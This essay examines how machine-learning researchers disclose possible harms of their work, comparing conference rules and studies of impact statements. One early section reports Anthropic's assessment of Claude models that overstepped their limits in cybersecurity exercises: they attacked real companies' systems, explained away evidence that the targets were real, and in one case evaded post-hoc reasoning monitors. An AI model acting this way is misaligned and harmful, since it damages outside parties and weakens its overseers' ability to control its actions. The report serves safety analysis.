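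Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control over an intelligent agent "extremely premature" because such fears presume that AI can carry out whatever objective people give it. This part of the argument has aged badly, since by 2026 AI agents could carry out long, difficult tasks and still do things nobody wanted.

### Agents that exceed their task

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages, instead of only giving answers for someone else to act on. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but the misconfigured test environment gave it access.

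In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and had pursued the task recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

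The models pursued only the exercise, so a test that recorded only whether they found the hidden information could have counted these runs as successes. The category covers agents only if "output" includes every action the agent takes, and if "correct" means staying within the limits of the task as well as completing it. For example, if someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop and it deletes the family photographs, the deletion is an incorrect output even though it frees up space.

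These limits are often unwritten. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. A human security tester would normally know not to attack a stranger's company, and it seems fair to hold an agent to the same standard. Otherwise developers could classify nearly any damaging output as correct by leaving the limits out of the instructions.

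The incidents involved both misuse and harmful model behaviour. The developers intended the exercises for an isolated environment, so connecting a model to the internet was an unintentional misuse, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The models would also have prevented the harm if they had stopped at the first good evidence that a target was real. Describing the incidents only as misuse would draw attention to the faulty set-up and away from the models' behaviour, which worried Anthropic more. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

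Agents' errors can also cause harm more directly. A landlord had to act on TransUnion's mistake before it caused harm, and could have questioned it first. An agent acts on its own mistake, so any check has to come from the people and software that monitor it. The people it affects may not even know whom to ask. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares them to Robodebt's victims and argues for registering agents, so that people can trace who was responsible for an action and on what authority it was taken.

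Anthropic tested whether its own monitors would have detected the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the incident as causing no real harm.

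## Which paths from research to harm authors should state

In the cases so far, the harm had already happened, so investigators could trace it back to its causes. Authors have to start from a finished paper and predict harm that may never happen. Suppose a researcher finds a quicker way to train neural networks. Her method helps everyone who trains one, including people who make deepfakes, track shoppers or build faulty fraud detectors. She could list every harm these people could cause, but the same list would fit thousands of other papers equally well. If she lists none, she may leave out a harm she could easily have foreseen.

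### What the conferences ask for

| | What authors should state | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Negative applications to which there is a "direct path" | That a generic training algorithm could speed up the making of deepfake models |
| ACL Rolling Review | Risks, if the authors see "a path" to any application (encouraged) | Nothing in particular |
| ICML | Risks "directly associated" with the methods, application or data | A comprehensive account of speculative uses of general-purpose methods |

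In NeurIPS's two examples, researchers who improve generative models, which produce images, text or sound, might point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. But researchers who develop a generic optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

The organisers don't define "direct", and their two versions of the rule differ slightly. On the website, authors should point out a direct path if they "see" one. In the template, which *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reproduces, they should do so if "there is" one. An author who overlooks a direct path therefore breaks only the template's version of the rule.

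ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* has nearly the same passage, but the editors removed "direct", so the rule covers more harms. They also changed "should" to "encourage", which makes the rule less strict for authors.

ICML expects authors to make a "reasonable effort" to identify the risks directly associated with their work. It excuses them from dealing comprehensively with general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". The word "comprehensively" suggests that a brief mention may still be appropriate.

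In early 2024, ICML also supplied a ready-made statement for authors who felt they had little to say. They could declare that their work had many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here" (quoted in Jessica Hullman, 2024, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*). ICML warned them that this statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper. ICML's research ethics guidelines do not contain the statement, but its other instructions may still include it.

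Under the NeurIPS rule, the researcher with the quicker training method can clearly leave deepfakes out. ACL Rolling Review would encourage her to discuss them if she saw any path from her method to them, however long. Under ICML's rule, the answer depends on whether deepfakes are a speculative use, and it is hard to argue that they are now that people make millions of them.

### Four meanings of "direct"

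A path from a paper to a harm could be direct in at least four senses:

- Few people have to act between publication and the harm.
- The harm is likely.
- The method is specific to the harmful use, so a large share of its users would cause harm.
- The method adds a lot to what abusers can already do.

The table applies these tests to a model that generates realistic faces, a general fine-tuning method (such as LoRA) and an optimiser. The harm in each case is a deepfake of a real person.

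| Test | Face generator | Fine-tuning method | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few steps? | Yes. A user adapts it to a victim and makes the picture. | Partly. Someone has to apply it to an image generator first. | No. Someone has to train a generator with it, and others have to adapt and use that generator. |
| Likely? | Yes, if it becomes popular | Yes, if it becomes popular | Yes, if it becomes popular |
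| Specific? | Fairly | No. It may work just as well on a model that writes medical letters. | No |
| Adds a lot? | Only if it beats the generators people can already download | Yes, if it lets people do at home what used to take a laboratory | Rarely |

The two NeurIPS examples fit the tests of steps and specificity, but not the likelihood test, which the optimiser passes as easily as the generator. A generator that is no better than free alternatives also fails the test of what it adds.

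The number of steps between research and harm depends on what counts as a step. The face generator seems close to the harm in this table, but a stricter count would include the person who hosts the model, the company that builds an app around it and the people who share the picture. A short path can also be less likely to lead to harm than a long one. If the harm requires five people to act, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, it follows 77% of the time. If it requires only two people, each also acting independently but with a 30% chance, it follows 9% of the time.

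The trouble with likelihood is that it depends mainly on how popular a method becomes. If N people use a method and each has a chance h of using it harmfully, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − h)^N

If h is 0.1%, this is about 1% for a method with ten users and over 99.9% for a method with ten thousand. Authors rarely know at submission whether their method will have ten users or ten thousand.

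A fuller estimate would include how much the method helps each abuser. If it cuts the cost of a harmful project by a fraction b, it saves abusers a total of N × h × b times the cost of one project. The invented figures below show how the tests can rank the same papers differently.

| | Users (N) | Harmful share (h) | Harmful users | Cost cut (b) | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face generator | 500 | 10% | 50 | 20% | 10 |
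| Fine-tuning method | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Optimiser | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The face generator is by far the most specific to deepfakes. The optimiser helps twice as many abusers, but helps each only a little. The fine-tuning method saves abusers ten times as much as the generator, but neither NeurIPS example covers it.

The most useful tests for disclosure seem to be specificity and how much a method adds, because they pick out facts that set one paper apart from others. A warning that an optimiser could help people make deepfakes is true of every optimiser. The LoRA paper could have said, without foreseeing deepfakes, that people with modest hardware would now be able to retrain large models for purposes the original developers had ruled out. That warning would have been specific to the paper and covered the harm that followed.

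### The case for stating every reasonable impact

Hecht and colleagues wanted much wider disclosure than any of these conferences now requires. They asked reviewers to insist on "all reasonable broader impacts" and did not exempt general methods. One of their examples is research on data storage and graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. Cheap storage and fast chips encouraged companies to collect everything they could about their users and keep it indefinitely, so researchers in these fields should discuss privacy even if they never handle personal data. This is the same kind of path as the one from an optimiser to deepfakes, which NeurIPS tells authors they can leave out.

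Hecht and colleagues mainly argue that authors already speculate when it suits them. Grant applicants who want to automate home care for older people promise lower costs and less repetitive work, but they don't mention the people who do that work now. There were more than a million of them in the United States alone when Hecht and colleagues were writing. Applicants who can foresee the savings can also foresee the lost jobs. Both predictions are equally uncertain, and the field already accepts that uncertainty when applicants predict benefits.

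They also wanted these claims to meet a scientific standard, with references to earlier research or reputable journalism. They would not reject a paper for doing more harm than good, but they expected reviewers to reject many papers for misrepresenting their impacts by leaving out the harm. They expected some authors to copy stock phrases from one paper to the next, and thought even this would be better than saying nothing about harm.

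Prunkl and colleagues are less confident, because one machine-learning technique can have a very wide range of applications, and their effects on society are hard to predict, even for the social scientists and ethicists who specialise in this. The group worries that short statements by people without that training could make the task look trivial and give readers a false sense of security about risks that the authors had missed or played down.

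The comparison with benefits is persuasive when authors claim benefits. An author who says her optimiser will speed up the search for new medicines can't dismiss deepfakes as too remote, because the two are about equally remote from her work. But the comparison gives no reason to require speculation about harms from an author who claims no benefit to society, and many theorists claim none. A fair rule might be that authors should trace harms as far from the research as they trace benefits.

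### Disagreements about facts

Some opponents of such wide disclosure make factual claims that evidence could settle, at least in principle. Others disagree about whose job it is to think about harm, or doubt that authors will do it honestly.

A common factual claim is that the harmful capability already exists. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes Biggs and colleagues, who described their method as an improvement on "existing capabilities" and concluded that it was unlikely to help people misuse technology that was "already available to anyone".

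That a capability already exists is a good argument when it is true. A fraudster who can download ten convincing voice cloners gains nothing from an eleventh of the same quality. But an existing capability can still be too slow or difficult for most abusers to use. Skilled people could make deepfakes before 2022, and it mattered a great deal that unskilled people could make them afterwards.

Small improvements also compound. If twenty successive papers each make a technique 10% better, the final version is almost seven times (1.1^20) as good as the original, even though each group could truthfully say that it had added little.

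The defence also conflicts with the threshold that Hecht and colleagues proposed, that the media had widely reported a harm. Newspapers mostly report harms that people are already causing, so the better known a misuse is, the more clearly it meets the threshold and the less a new paper is likely to add to it. Authors can satisfy both sides by naming the misuse and the best tool already publicly available for it, then reporting how much faster or cheaper their own method is, so that readers can check the claim that little has changed.

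#### Whether anyone would use the prison-term system

The main factual question in the dispute over the system that predicts prison sentences was how likely a harmful use was. Leins and colleagues had questioned whether a conference should have published the paper. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) replied in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* that a harmful use must have "a real probability, not just a theoretical possibility". They saw no evidence that the Chinese authorities planned to use such a system in their courts, and thought the chance was small or almost entirely theoretical. They acknowledged that they were not experts on Chinese law or politics and could be wrong.

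They applied the same test to the data. Leins and colleagues feared that surnames and places could identify defendants, especially those from ethnic minorities or sparsely populated areas. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras answered that the judgments were already public, so a research dataset of them added practically no risk. Neither side measured how easily someone could identify a defendant from the dataset, though this would have been fairly simple to do.

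Their doubt that courts will use the system is a weaker argument than they suggest, because the researchers who built it recommended it for reviewing sentences and hoped it would make justice fairer and more efficient. If no court ever uses it, those benefits are as theoretical as the harms. The low probability of use may be a reason to publish, but it doesn't justify describing the benefits of that use while leaving out its harms.

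#### Whether naming a misuse helps abusers

Some researchers worry that a paper describing a misuse will give people the idea. The worry has a serious basis in biology. Leins and colleagues recount how Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, found a way to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets, a change that made it potentially very harmful to humans. The Dutch government objected to publication and made him apply for an export licence, which it later granted.

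The dangerous information in that case was the method. A terrorist would have learned nothing new from a warning that the altered virus could harm people. The same seems true of most AI papers. The warning "People could use this model to make nude images of classmates" describes a harm that abusers already know about, but a list of the settings that work best for it would help them. Authors can usually state who might do what to whom without explaining how. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of AI agents that do scientific work, may be an example, since its checklist answer describes the discussion of misuse as "at a high level".

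OpenAI's very public warning about its language model GPT-2 did not lead to any obvious wave of misuse. In February 2019, the company warned that people could adapt the model to write fake propaganda, and released only a small version. Many researchers objected, and some suspected that OpenAI was trying to create hype. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages over nine months, studied their effects with other organisations and found minimal evidence of misuse. This is only a little evidence about the effect of such warnings, because it covers one fairly weak model over a short period, and misuse of generated text is hard to detect.

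Fear of helping abusers also can't explain much of the silence about misuse in research on AI agents that attack computer systems. That fear should be strongest there, because such agents are very specific to a harmful use and few steps separate them from the harm. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on these agents and found that only 57% recognised that the work could serve both good and bad ends. The rest had already described an attacking agent, so admitting that attackers might want one would have revealed nothing new.

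Of the papers that recognised this danger, 52% offered at least general advice on defence, compared with 9% of the rest. For concrete countermeasures, the figures were 23% and 4%, but that difference could be due to chance because the sample is so small. Careful authors may both write about misuse and work on defences, so the comparison can't show that the first leads to the second.

#### Whether authors can judge

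Hullman doubts that machine-learning researchers are qualified to write about social consequences, because they are trained and inclined to solve technical problems. She also sees a contradiction in the usual case for impact statements. Supporters say the consequences of research are not obvious and need careful reflection, yet they expect people who have never considered those consequences to describe them well in a few sentences, perhaps just before a deadline.

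Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft of Hullman's post, pointed out that the requirement is based on the assumption that authors are in a unique position to comment on harm before anyone deploys their work. Hullman partly agrees, since authors know the details better than most critics. Prunkl and colleagues also think researchers are well placed to anticipate applications and technical failures.

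Both views can be right, because the four tests call for different knowledge. Researchers who build a face generator know how many photographs it needs, what hardware it runs on and how it compares with earlier models, so they are the best people to judge what it adds. But they have no special insight into how many teenagers will use it on their classmates. If a conference wants a reliable estimate of that, it has to ask someone else or tell authors to cite research on it.

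### Disagreements about responsibility

People who agree on the facts could still disagree about who should write them down. Theorists often see no particular application to discuss. In *How to Boost Any Loss Function*, Nock and Mansour (2024) study boosting, which combines many classifiers that are each only slightly better than guessing into a strong one. They show that boosting can work with almost any loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors, without using the function's derivatives. They answered "NA" on broader impacts because "Our paper is a theory paper", and gave the same reason for reporting no error bars.

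The case for this answer is that the theorem doesn't lead to any particular application. People could use boosting to sort medical scans, loan applications or spam, and Nock and Mansour know no more than anyone else about which of these will go wrong. They could honestly have written a paragraph on unfair loans, but it would have taught readers nothing about their result.

Still, calling work theoretical doesn't settle whether it could lead to harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 impact statements from 2020. In 27, authors said their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 30 others, authors also called their work theoretical but described possible or indirect consequences. One group, for example, thought its results could help people design tools that stop online activity from leaking private information. A theorem about leaks has a fairly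 obvious use, so a better reason for writing "NA" would be that the authors looked for a use their theorem makes easier and found none.

*PotARCin* (2026), which presents a test of abstract reasoning for AI models, gives a softer version of the same answer. In the checklist, the researchers write that the work focuses on benchmark design and that they "do not expect a large societal impact". A reader can't tell whether they expect a small impact or none.

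#### Researchers who leave it to the product team

Researchers in companies often know that others will use their work, and expect those users to deal with any harm. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. Many of them thought that research affects society only when a company builds it into a product. One, who makes graphics software more efficient, saw no need to consider effects on society because the results were "tools for other researchers".

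Five participants said explicitly that product teams should bear the main responsibility. One worked with product teams whose non-disclosure agreements kept researchers from learning whether a product would use their work. Another said that once a product team takes the results, "you basically lose control". A third thought it unfair to expect researchers to reduce harms when "the product people are the ones who misuse our research".

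A product team may not know where a method fails or what other people could do with it, so if the researcher writes nothing down, possibly nobody will connect those risks to the product. She can describe what she knows without accepting blame for what the team does next, and it does seem unfair to blame her for a decision that colleagues hid from her. In the interviews, participants who considered negative impacts frequently thought only of customers and intended users, so they would miss harm to outsiders, such as the visitor whom a shopping centre tracks.

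The researchers found participants through personal contacts, company mailing lists and recommendations, so they can't show how common these views are. They do show that whether a path to harm is "direct" can depend on how a company is organised. The same method is one step from the public if its inventor works with the product team, but otherwise the number of steps is unknown.

#### The hammer argument

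Another way to refuse responsibility is to point out that people can misuse anything. In October 2024, a group for researchers who work on text-generation software surveyed its members about dual use at the request of the ACL's executive board. Emiel van Miltenburg reported the results in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025). One respondent called the question "ridiculous" and compared it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Another accepted that people could use the technology maliciously but did not consider that specific to it.

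This objection would be fair if a warning applied equally to all tools, but text generators have harms of their own. Three respondents mentioned scams, in which a generator can tailor a message to each victim. Others named fake news, lost creative jobs, and readers who rely on incorrect generated text. Van Miltenburg's own reply is that academics have a duty to ask how their work affects society, because they have the privilege of being paid by society to acquire and share knowledge.

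Only 23 of the 400 to 500 people on the mailing list responded, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Even so, only seven said some topics in their field were ethically or legally out of bounds. Their examples included manipulation, impersonation and military applications. Van Miltenburg thinks there can be good reasons to study every topic they named, with care.

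Part of the disagreement comes from the term "dual use". Van Miltenburg follows Hovy and Spruit, who introduced the term to language research in 2016 and applied it to unintended consequences that make people's lives worse. He contrasts this with a narrower definition from Kaffee and colleagues (2023), "the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts". Authors would have to consider the well-meaning teacher who grades essays with a spelling tool under the broad definition, but could leave her out under the narrow one because it covers only deliberate abuse.

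#### Academic freedom and "moralism"

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras make the most developed argument against placing this responsibility on researchers. They define academic freedom as scholars' freedom to choose their topics and standards without undue outside pressure, and note that the ACM's code of ethics does not list it among its general principles. They justify academic freedom by arguing that society learns more when researchers can pursue many lines of enquiry, including controversial ones, and that researchers have a right to seek the truth whatever the consequences, much as artists have a right to make work that offends people.

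On either view, they argue, a conference should presume that research may go ahead, and a critic who fears a harmful use should have to show that the risk is real. They charge people with "moralism" for holding research to moral standards beyond the law and a few basic norms, such as not harming others. They compare a research community that does this to a government that tells its citizens which way of life is best.

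The burden of proof they propose makes sense for rejecting a paper but seems backwards for disclosure, because the authors have most of the relevant information. An outside critic of a voice cloner may be unable to find out how few seconds of speech it needs unless the authors report it.

The argument about moralism hardly applies to disclosure. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras base their limit on John Stuart Mill's view that people should be free to pursue their own ends as long as they don't harm others. An impact statement is about harm to others. An author can report that a system could keep a defendant in prison too long without adopting anyone's idea of the good life.

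They also object that ethical standards differ around the world. They ask why a researcher in Singapore should have to meet the European Union's standard for protecting personal data, which, like Australia's, is much stricter than those in many other places. Bender summarises them as wanting the field to default to the most permissive position, but they only ask conferences to be flexible and respect reasonable disagreement, and they deny that any automatic rule can settle such cases. Disclosure can accommodate much of this disagreement because, as Hecht and colleagues point out, authors and reviewers can list an effect without agreeing on whether it is good or bad.

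Leins and colleagues are unsure who should decide. They doubt that the ACL should act as an ethical gatekeeper or has the resources to do so. They suggest documenting every new dataset, and perhaps requiring a structured risk assessment for each release of code or a model, with a plan for managing any risks found. Because they thought the problem with the prison-term system was its main purpose rather than misuse, such an assessment would also need to cover intended uses.

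### Disagreements about incentives

An author may have good reasons not to mention a harm, even if she knows about it and accepts that she should. Prunkl and colleagues expect that authors will write about minor risks, or about those that don't threaten their employer. A company may want to protect its products or avoid providing evidence for a later lawsuit. Writing the statement also takes time from the rest of the paper, which matters more for acceptance.

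If a rule broadly asks for harms to which the research has a "direct path", an author who would rather not mention surveillance can sincerely convince herself that the path from her object detector to a police camera is indirect. A rule that named the facts to report, such as the number of photographs a face generator needs, would be harder to avoid, but it would also be longer and would need revising as the technology changed.

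Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020. Respondents expressed "nonchalance" about the impact statement and found it a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it. They were unsure how reviewers would assess it and wanted examples.

Deng and colleagues cite interviews in which Do and colleagues found that academic computing researchers often lacked training, experience and the chance to work with experts from other fields. Considering unintended consequences could also conflict with publishing quickly. Rubambiza and colleagues found that researchers may care a great deal about their effect on society but compromise to satisfy funders, collaborators and reviewers.

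The same incentives affected a study by Deng and colleagues, who wanted researchers to try out a template for one week to assess the impact of a current project. Some full-time researchers were reluctant because rivals might learn of their unpublished ideas, and others hesitated to give up the time, so the team recruited 15 interns instead.

Hullman suggests that authors discuss possible harms in the related work section, citing critical research and adding their own thoughts only where they find a gap. This builds on an existing habit, since authors already expect trouble for overlooking a relevant paper. The critics they cite also have less reason than the authors to play down the harm. Many authors write that section early, so a few might notice a problem in time to change the project.

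One commenter under Hullman's post predicted that her plan would backfire. Authors in a hurry would cite any critical paper they could find, regardless of quality, and a few early critiques would collect thousands of citations while better ones went unread. A vacuous statement only wastes time. The objection seems strongest for new methods that nobody has criticised yet, because authors required to cite critiques would cite irrelevant ones. For a face generator, the plan would probably improve on what most authors could write unaided, because there is already a lot of research on deepfakes.

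The same commenter proposed an experiment in which NeurIPS would exempt a random half of its papers from the statement and check a year later whether their effects on society looked any worse. Random assignment would control for the fact that careful authors write better statements anyway. But a year may be too short, since most papers have no visible effect on society in that time and the harm from the others may not appear until someone builds a product.

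## What authors disclose and what ethics review changes

NeurIPS required impact statements for only a year, so researchers can roughly compare statements by authors who had to discuss harm with statements by authors who could choose whether to. Researchers have no randomised experiment on impact statements.

### What authors wrote when they had to

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came from the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

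In 185 papers (10%), authors opted out by saying, in effect, that the question did not apply to them. The researchers read every statement of 60 words or fewer and assumed that anything longer was a real attempt to answer. They found 74 of the short statements ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. Counting all 74 would have raised the share to 11%, and counting none would have lowered it to 7%.

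Disclosure varied much more by field than by country or type of employer. Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, but only 2% of applications papers. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though the organisers had told them they didn't need to. Authors in computer vision wrote 166 words on average, compared with 223 in language research (excluding the GPT-3 paper). This is a little surprising, because so much vision research uses data about people.

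Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and a fifth of the statements had no synonym of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals describes a benefit without using any of these words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted their contents by theme. The last column of the table gives the category of harm that each theme most resembles. The researchers did not record these categories themselves.

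| Theme | Statements | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 72 (24%) | Often harm from incorrect outputs, but a system can also reproduce past discrimination correctly |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 (21.3%) | Harm from incorrect outputs |
| Privacy | 58 (19.3%) | Harm under correct operation or misuse |
| Environment | 30 (10%) | Harm under correct operation, or none if the damage comes from training the model |
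| Labour | 19 (6.3%) | Harm under correct operation |
| Media, mainly misinformation | 18 (6%) | Misuse |

Each theme includes benefits as well as harms, so these percentages are upper limits on how often authors disclosed harm. Authors mostly mentioned robustness as a strength of their method, and some wrote about privacy because their work protects it. The theme that covers lost jobs, the clearest example of harm under correct operation, appeared in 19 of the 300 statements, and some of those discussed only higher productivity.

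The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 90 statements (30%). Authors usually presented it as a good thing without saying who would benefit. A faster method can save electricity but also lower the cost of running face recognition on every camera in a city.

### Which categories authors cover

No published study appears to have sorted impact statements into misuse, harm under correct operation and harm from incorrect outputs. The closest is *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), which covers 231 statements from NeurIPS 2021. Authors described malicious users in 33 of these statements (14%) and improper applications in 41 (18%).

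"Improper applications" covers both using a method for the wrong purpose and failures that occur because an assumption doesn't hold. One group warned that its software for cleaning up grainy images might not work if the noise didn't follow the expected pattern. Whether a resulting harm counts as misuse depends on whether the developers had ruled out such images, so misuse could appear in between 14% and 32% of the statements.

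Liu and colleagues did not code for harm under correct operation. They noticed that authors repeatedly raised the same few dangers, such as deepfakes, fake news and invasive surveillance, and often blamed them on bad actors. They advised authors to consider what could go wrong when well-intentioned people use the technology, which would cover much of the two categories other than misuse.

For *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (2022), Benotti and Blackburn read the ethics section of every long paper that had one at ACL's main 2021 conference. Of these 90 sections, 74% described benefits, 52% described harms and 23% described harms to vulnerable groups. Another 20% did none of these, and mostly stated only that the work carried no risk, that the annotators were paid fairly or that a review board had approved the study. Benotti and Blackburn used a single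 code for harm from intended use, failure and misuse, so their numbers don't show how often each was described. They remark that what counts as misuse is less clear than what counts as harm to a vulnerable group.

A proper count would run into that difficulty whenever authors left the intended use unstated. Some statements would be easy to classify. Mate and colleagues, whose algorithm helps plan the work of community health workers, wrote that it could make a wrong recommendation if a worker entered the wrong data, which is a harm from incorrect output. They also described a harm under correct operation, since the algorithm might encourage health services to replace some of those workers with automated calls and texts.

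*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined the 133 papers at the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), whose members develop software that analyses and generates music. Twenty-nine papers discussed at least one ethical implication of the work they presented. Of these, thirteen mentioned copyright infringement, eight mentioned musicians and sound engineers losing work, and five mentioned people imitating someone's voice. At most two mentioned a deepfake detector wrongly flagging genuine music.

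Among the music researchers who discussed harm, 28% mentioned jobs. They were over four times as likely to do so as 2020 NeurIPS authors were to mention any effect on work. One likely reason is that a music generator obviously competes with musicians, and many of these researchers probably know some. A researcher who improves a general training method has no such person in mind.

Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, most of them from large companies or established research groups. Thirteen had an ethics statement. Seven of those mentioned effects on artists' work, but only two mentioned copyright infringement and none mentioned the environment. The researchers suspect that companies are wary of admitting that their models might infringe copyright. It is hard to be sure from 13 statements, but the pattern fits Prunkl and colleagues' expectation that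 authors would avoid mentioning risks that threaten their employers.

### What happens when disclosure is optional

In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required them to. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. The year before, 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt at one.

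Their search could have missed discussions that used other words. They checked 12 random papers from the 1,566 without a match, and none discussed societal impact. Twelve is a small sample, but if more than about 22% of the 1,566 had discussed it, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been below 5%. The true share for 2021 was therefore probably below half, and the drop from 90% is real.

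Other conferences that leave the choice to authors have had similar results.

| Conference | Rule | Papers with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, but authors could say it didn't apply | 90% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged, within the page limit | 33% |
| ACL 2021 | Optional, with extra space | 16% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional, with an extra page | 28% |
| New Interfaces for Musical Expression, 2024 and 2025 | Required | 98% of AI papers |

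The rows are only roughly comparable. Benotti and Blackburn, for example, searched for section titles, so they would have missed a discussion of harm in a paper's conclusion. They also found that the share at ACL rose to 23% in 2022. Still, giving authors free space is not enough to get most of them to write about harm.

Authors write statements when they are required to, but the wording of the requirement largely determines what they include. New Interfaces for Musical Expression, a conference on new musical instruments, asks authors about funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare. Of the conference's 50 papers on AI, 49 included the statement, but few of these went much beyond funding and recruitment. At NeurIPS in 2020, some authors copied the organisers' suggested sentence that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

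Barnett and colleagues want music conferences to require a page on ethics and to collect it a week before the paper, so that authors can't leave it until the last night. They dismiss the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious. Their evidence suggests that a required page would help only if the conference asked directly about harm. Asking authors three separate questions, as NAACL asked its reviewers, would probably lead them to disclose more than one question with three examples, but no conference seems to have compared the two.

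### Checklist answers since 2024

The completed checklists are public, so recent answers to the question on broader impacts would be fairly easy to count. The closest thing to such a count comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, reported in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024). Authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers with checklists to an AI assistant before the deadline. They had answered "yes" to most questions, but a large share had answered "NA" to the one on broader impacts. These authors cared enough about the checklist to seek help with it, so they may not resemble other authors.

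A reader may learn little from a "yes" or "no" alone. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of the theory behind image generators, answers "yes" and explains that the work is mostly theoretical and raises no societal or ethical concern. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "no" because it discusses only a benefit, which is that its statistical method makes it harder to manipulate data until a result looks significant. The "no" is more informative because it makes clear that the paper doesn't discuss harms.

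*Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), which improves software that outlines objects in images, also answered "no". It said that any impacts would be indirect and depend on how people deploy such software. That is true of nearly all computer vision, including the methods that companies have used in surveillance patents.

A theory paper can disclose a specific possible harm in two sentences. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) presents mathematical limits on how well certain AI models can reason. In their checklist, the researchers warn that someone could cite these results to certify a model as reliable for important decisions instead of testing it on the task. They call any path to malicious misuse indirect. Because the warning describes an unintentional misuse of their particular theorem, an engineer who reads it knows what to avoid.

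Papers on human-computer interaction also rarely mention some harms. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) reviewed 153 papers that used large language models, all from CHI, the field's leading conference. Only three mentioned that a model might produce hate speech, and one discussed environmental damage.

### What companies report when they release a model

Many of the most capable AI models are now released with a company report and no conference paper, so no checklist applies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) analysed 186 such reports and 248 later sources, most of them independent evaluations. It scored each for detail on seven topics, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enough detail to understand the test and its results. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations averaged 2.64.

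The comparison favors the independent evaluators, because Reuel and colleagues found their work by searching for studies of each topic, whereas a release report scores zero on every topic it leaves out. The trend among developers is more informative. Developers evidently know how to report environmental costs, since the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 on that topic, but the average was only 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025.

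The researchers interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that bias got reasonable attention but was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Reporting on bias had declined, although the average score recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 between the last two quarters the researchers studied. It is too early to tell whether that recovery will last.

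Outsiders can make up for much of what developers omit about incorrect outputs, because anyone with access to a model can test, for example, whether it gives worse answers in one dialect than another. But they can make up for very little of what developers omit about harm under correct operation, because they cannot find out how much electricity a model's training used or what the workers who labelled its data were paid. Developers mentioned the conditions of those workers in only 8% of release reports. The researchers left out tests of dangers such as biological weapons, so the study does not cover the most serious kinds of misuse.

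### Tools that help people foresee harm

Some authors leave out harms because they never thought of them. In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested whether examples help authors think of them. Their system uses a language model to find reports of harm in technology magazines, summarise them and sort them by the part of life affected, such as health or politics. At the time it held about 5,700 summaries.

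Nine computer science researchers were asked to list undesirable consequences of their own field (social media, voice assistants or virtual reality). They first worked from memory, then searched online, then used BLIP, with up to 15 minutes for each stage.

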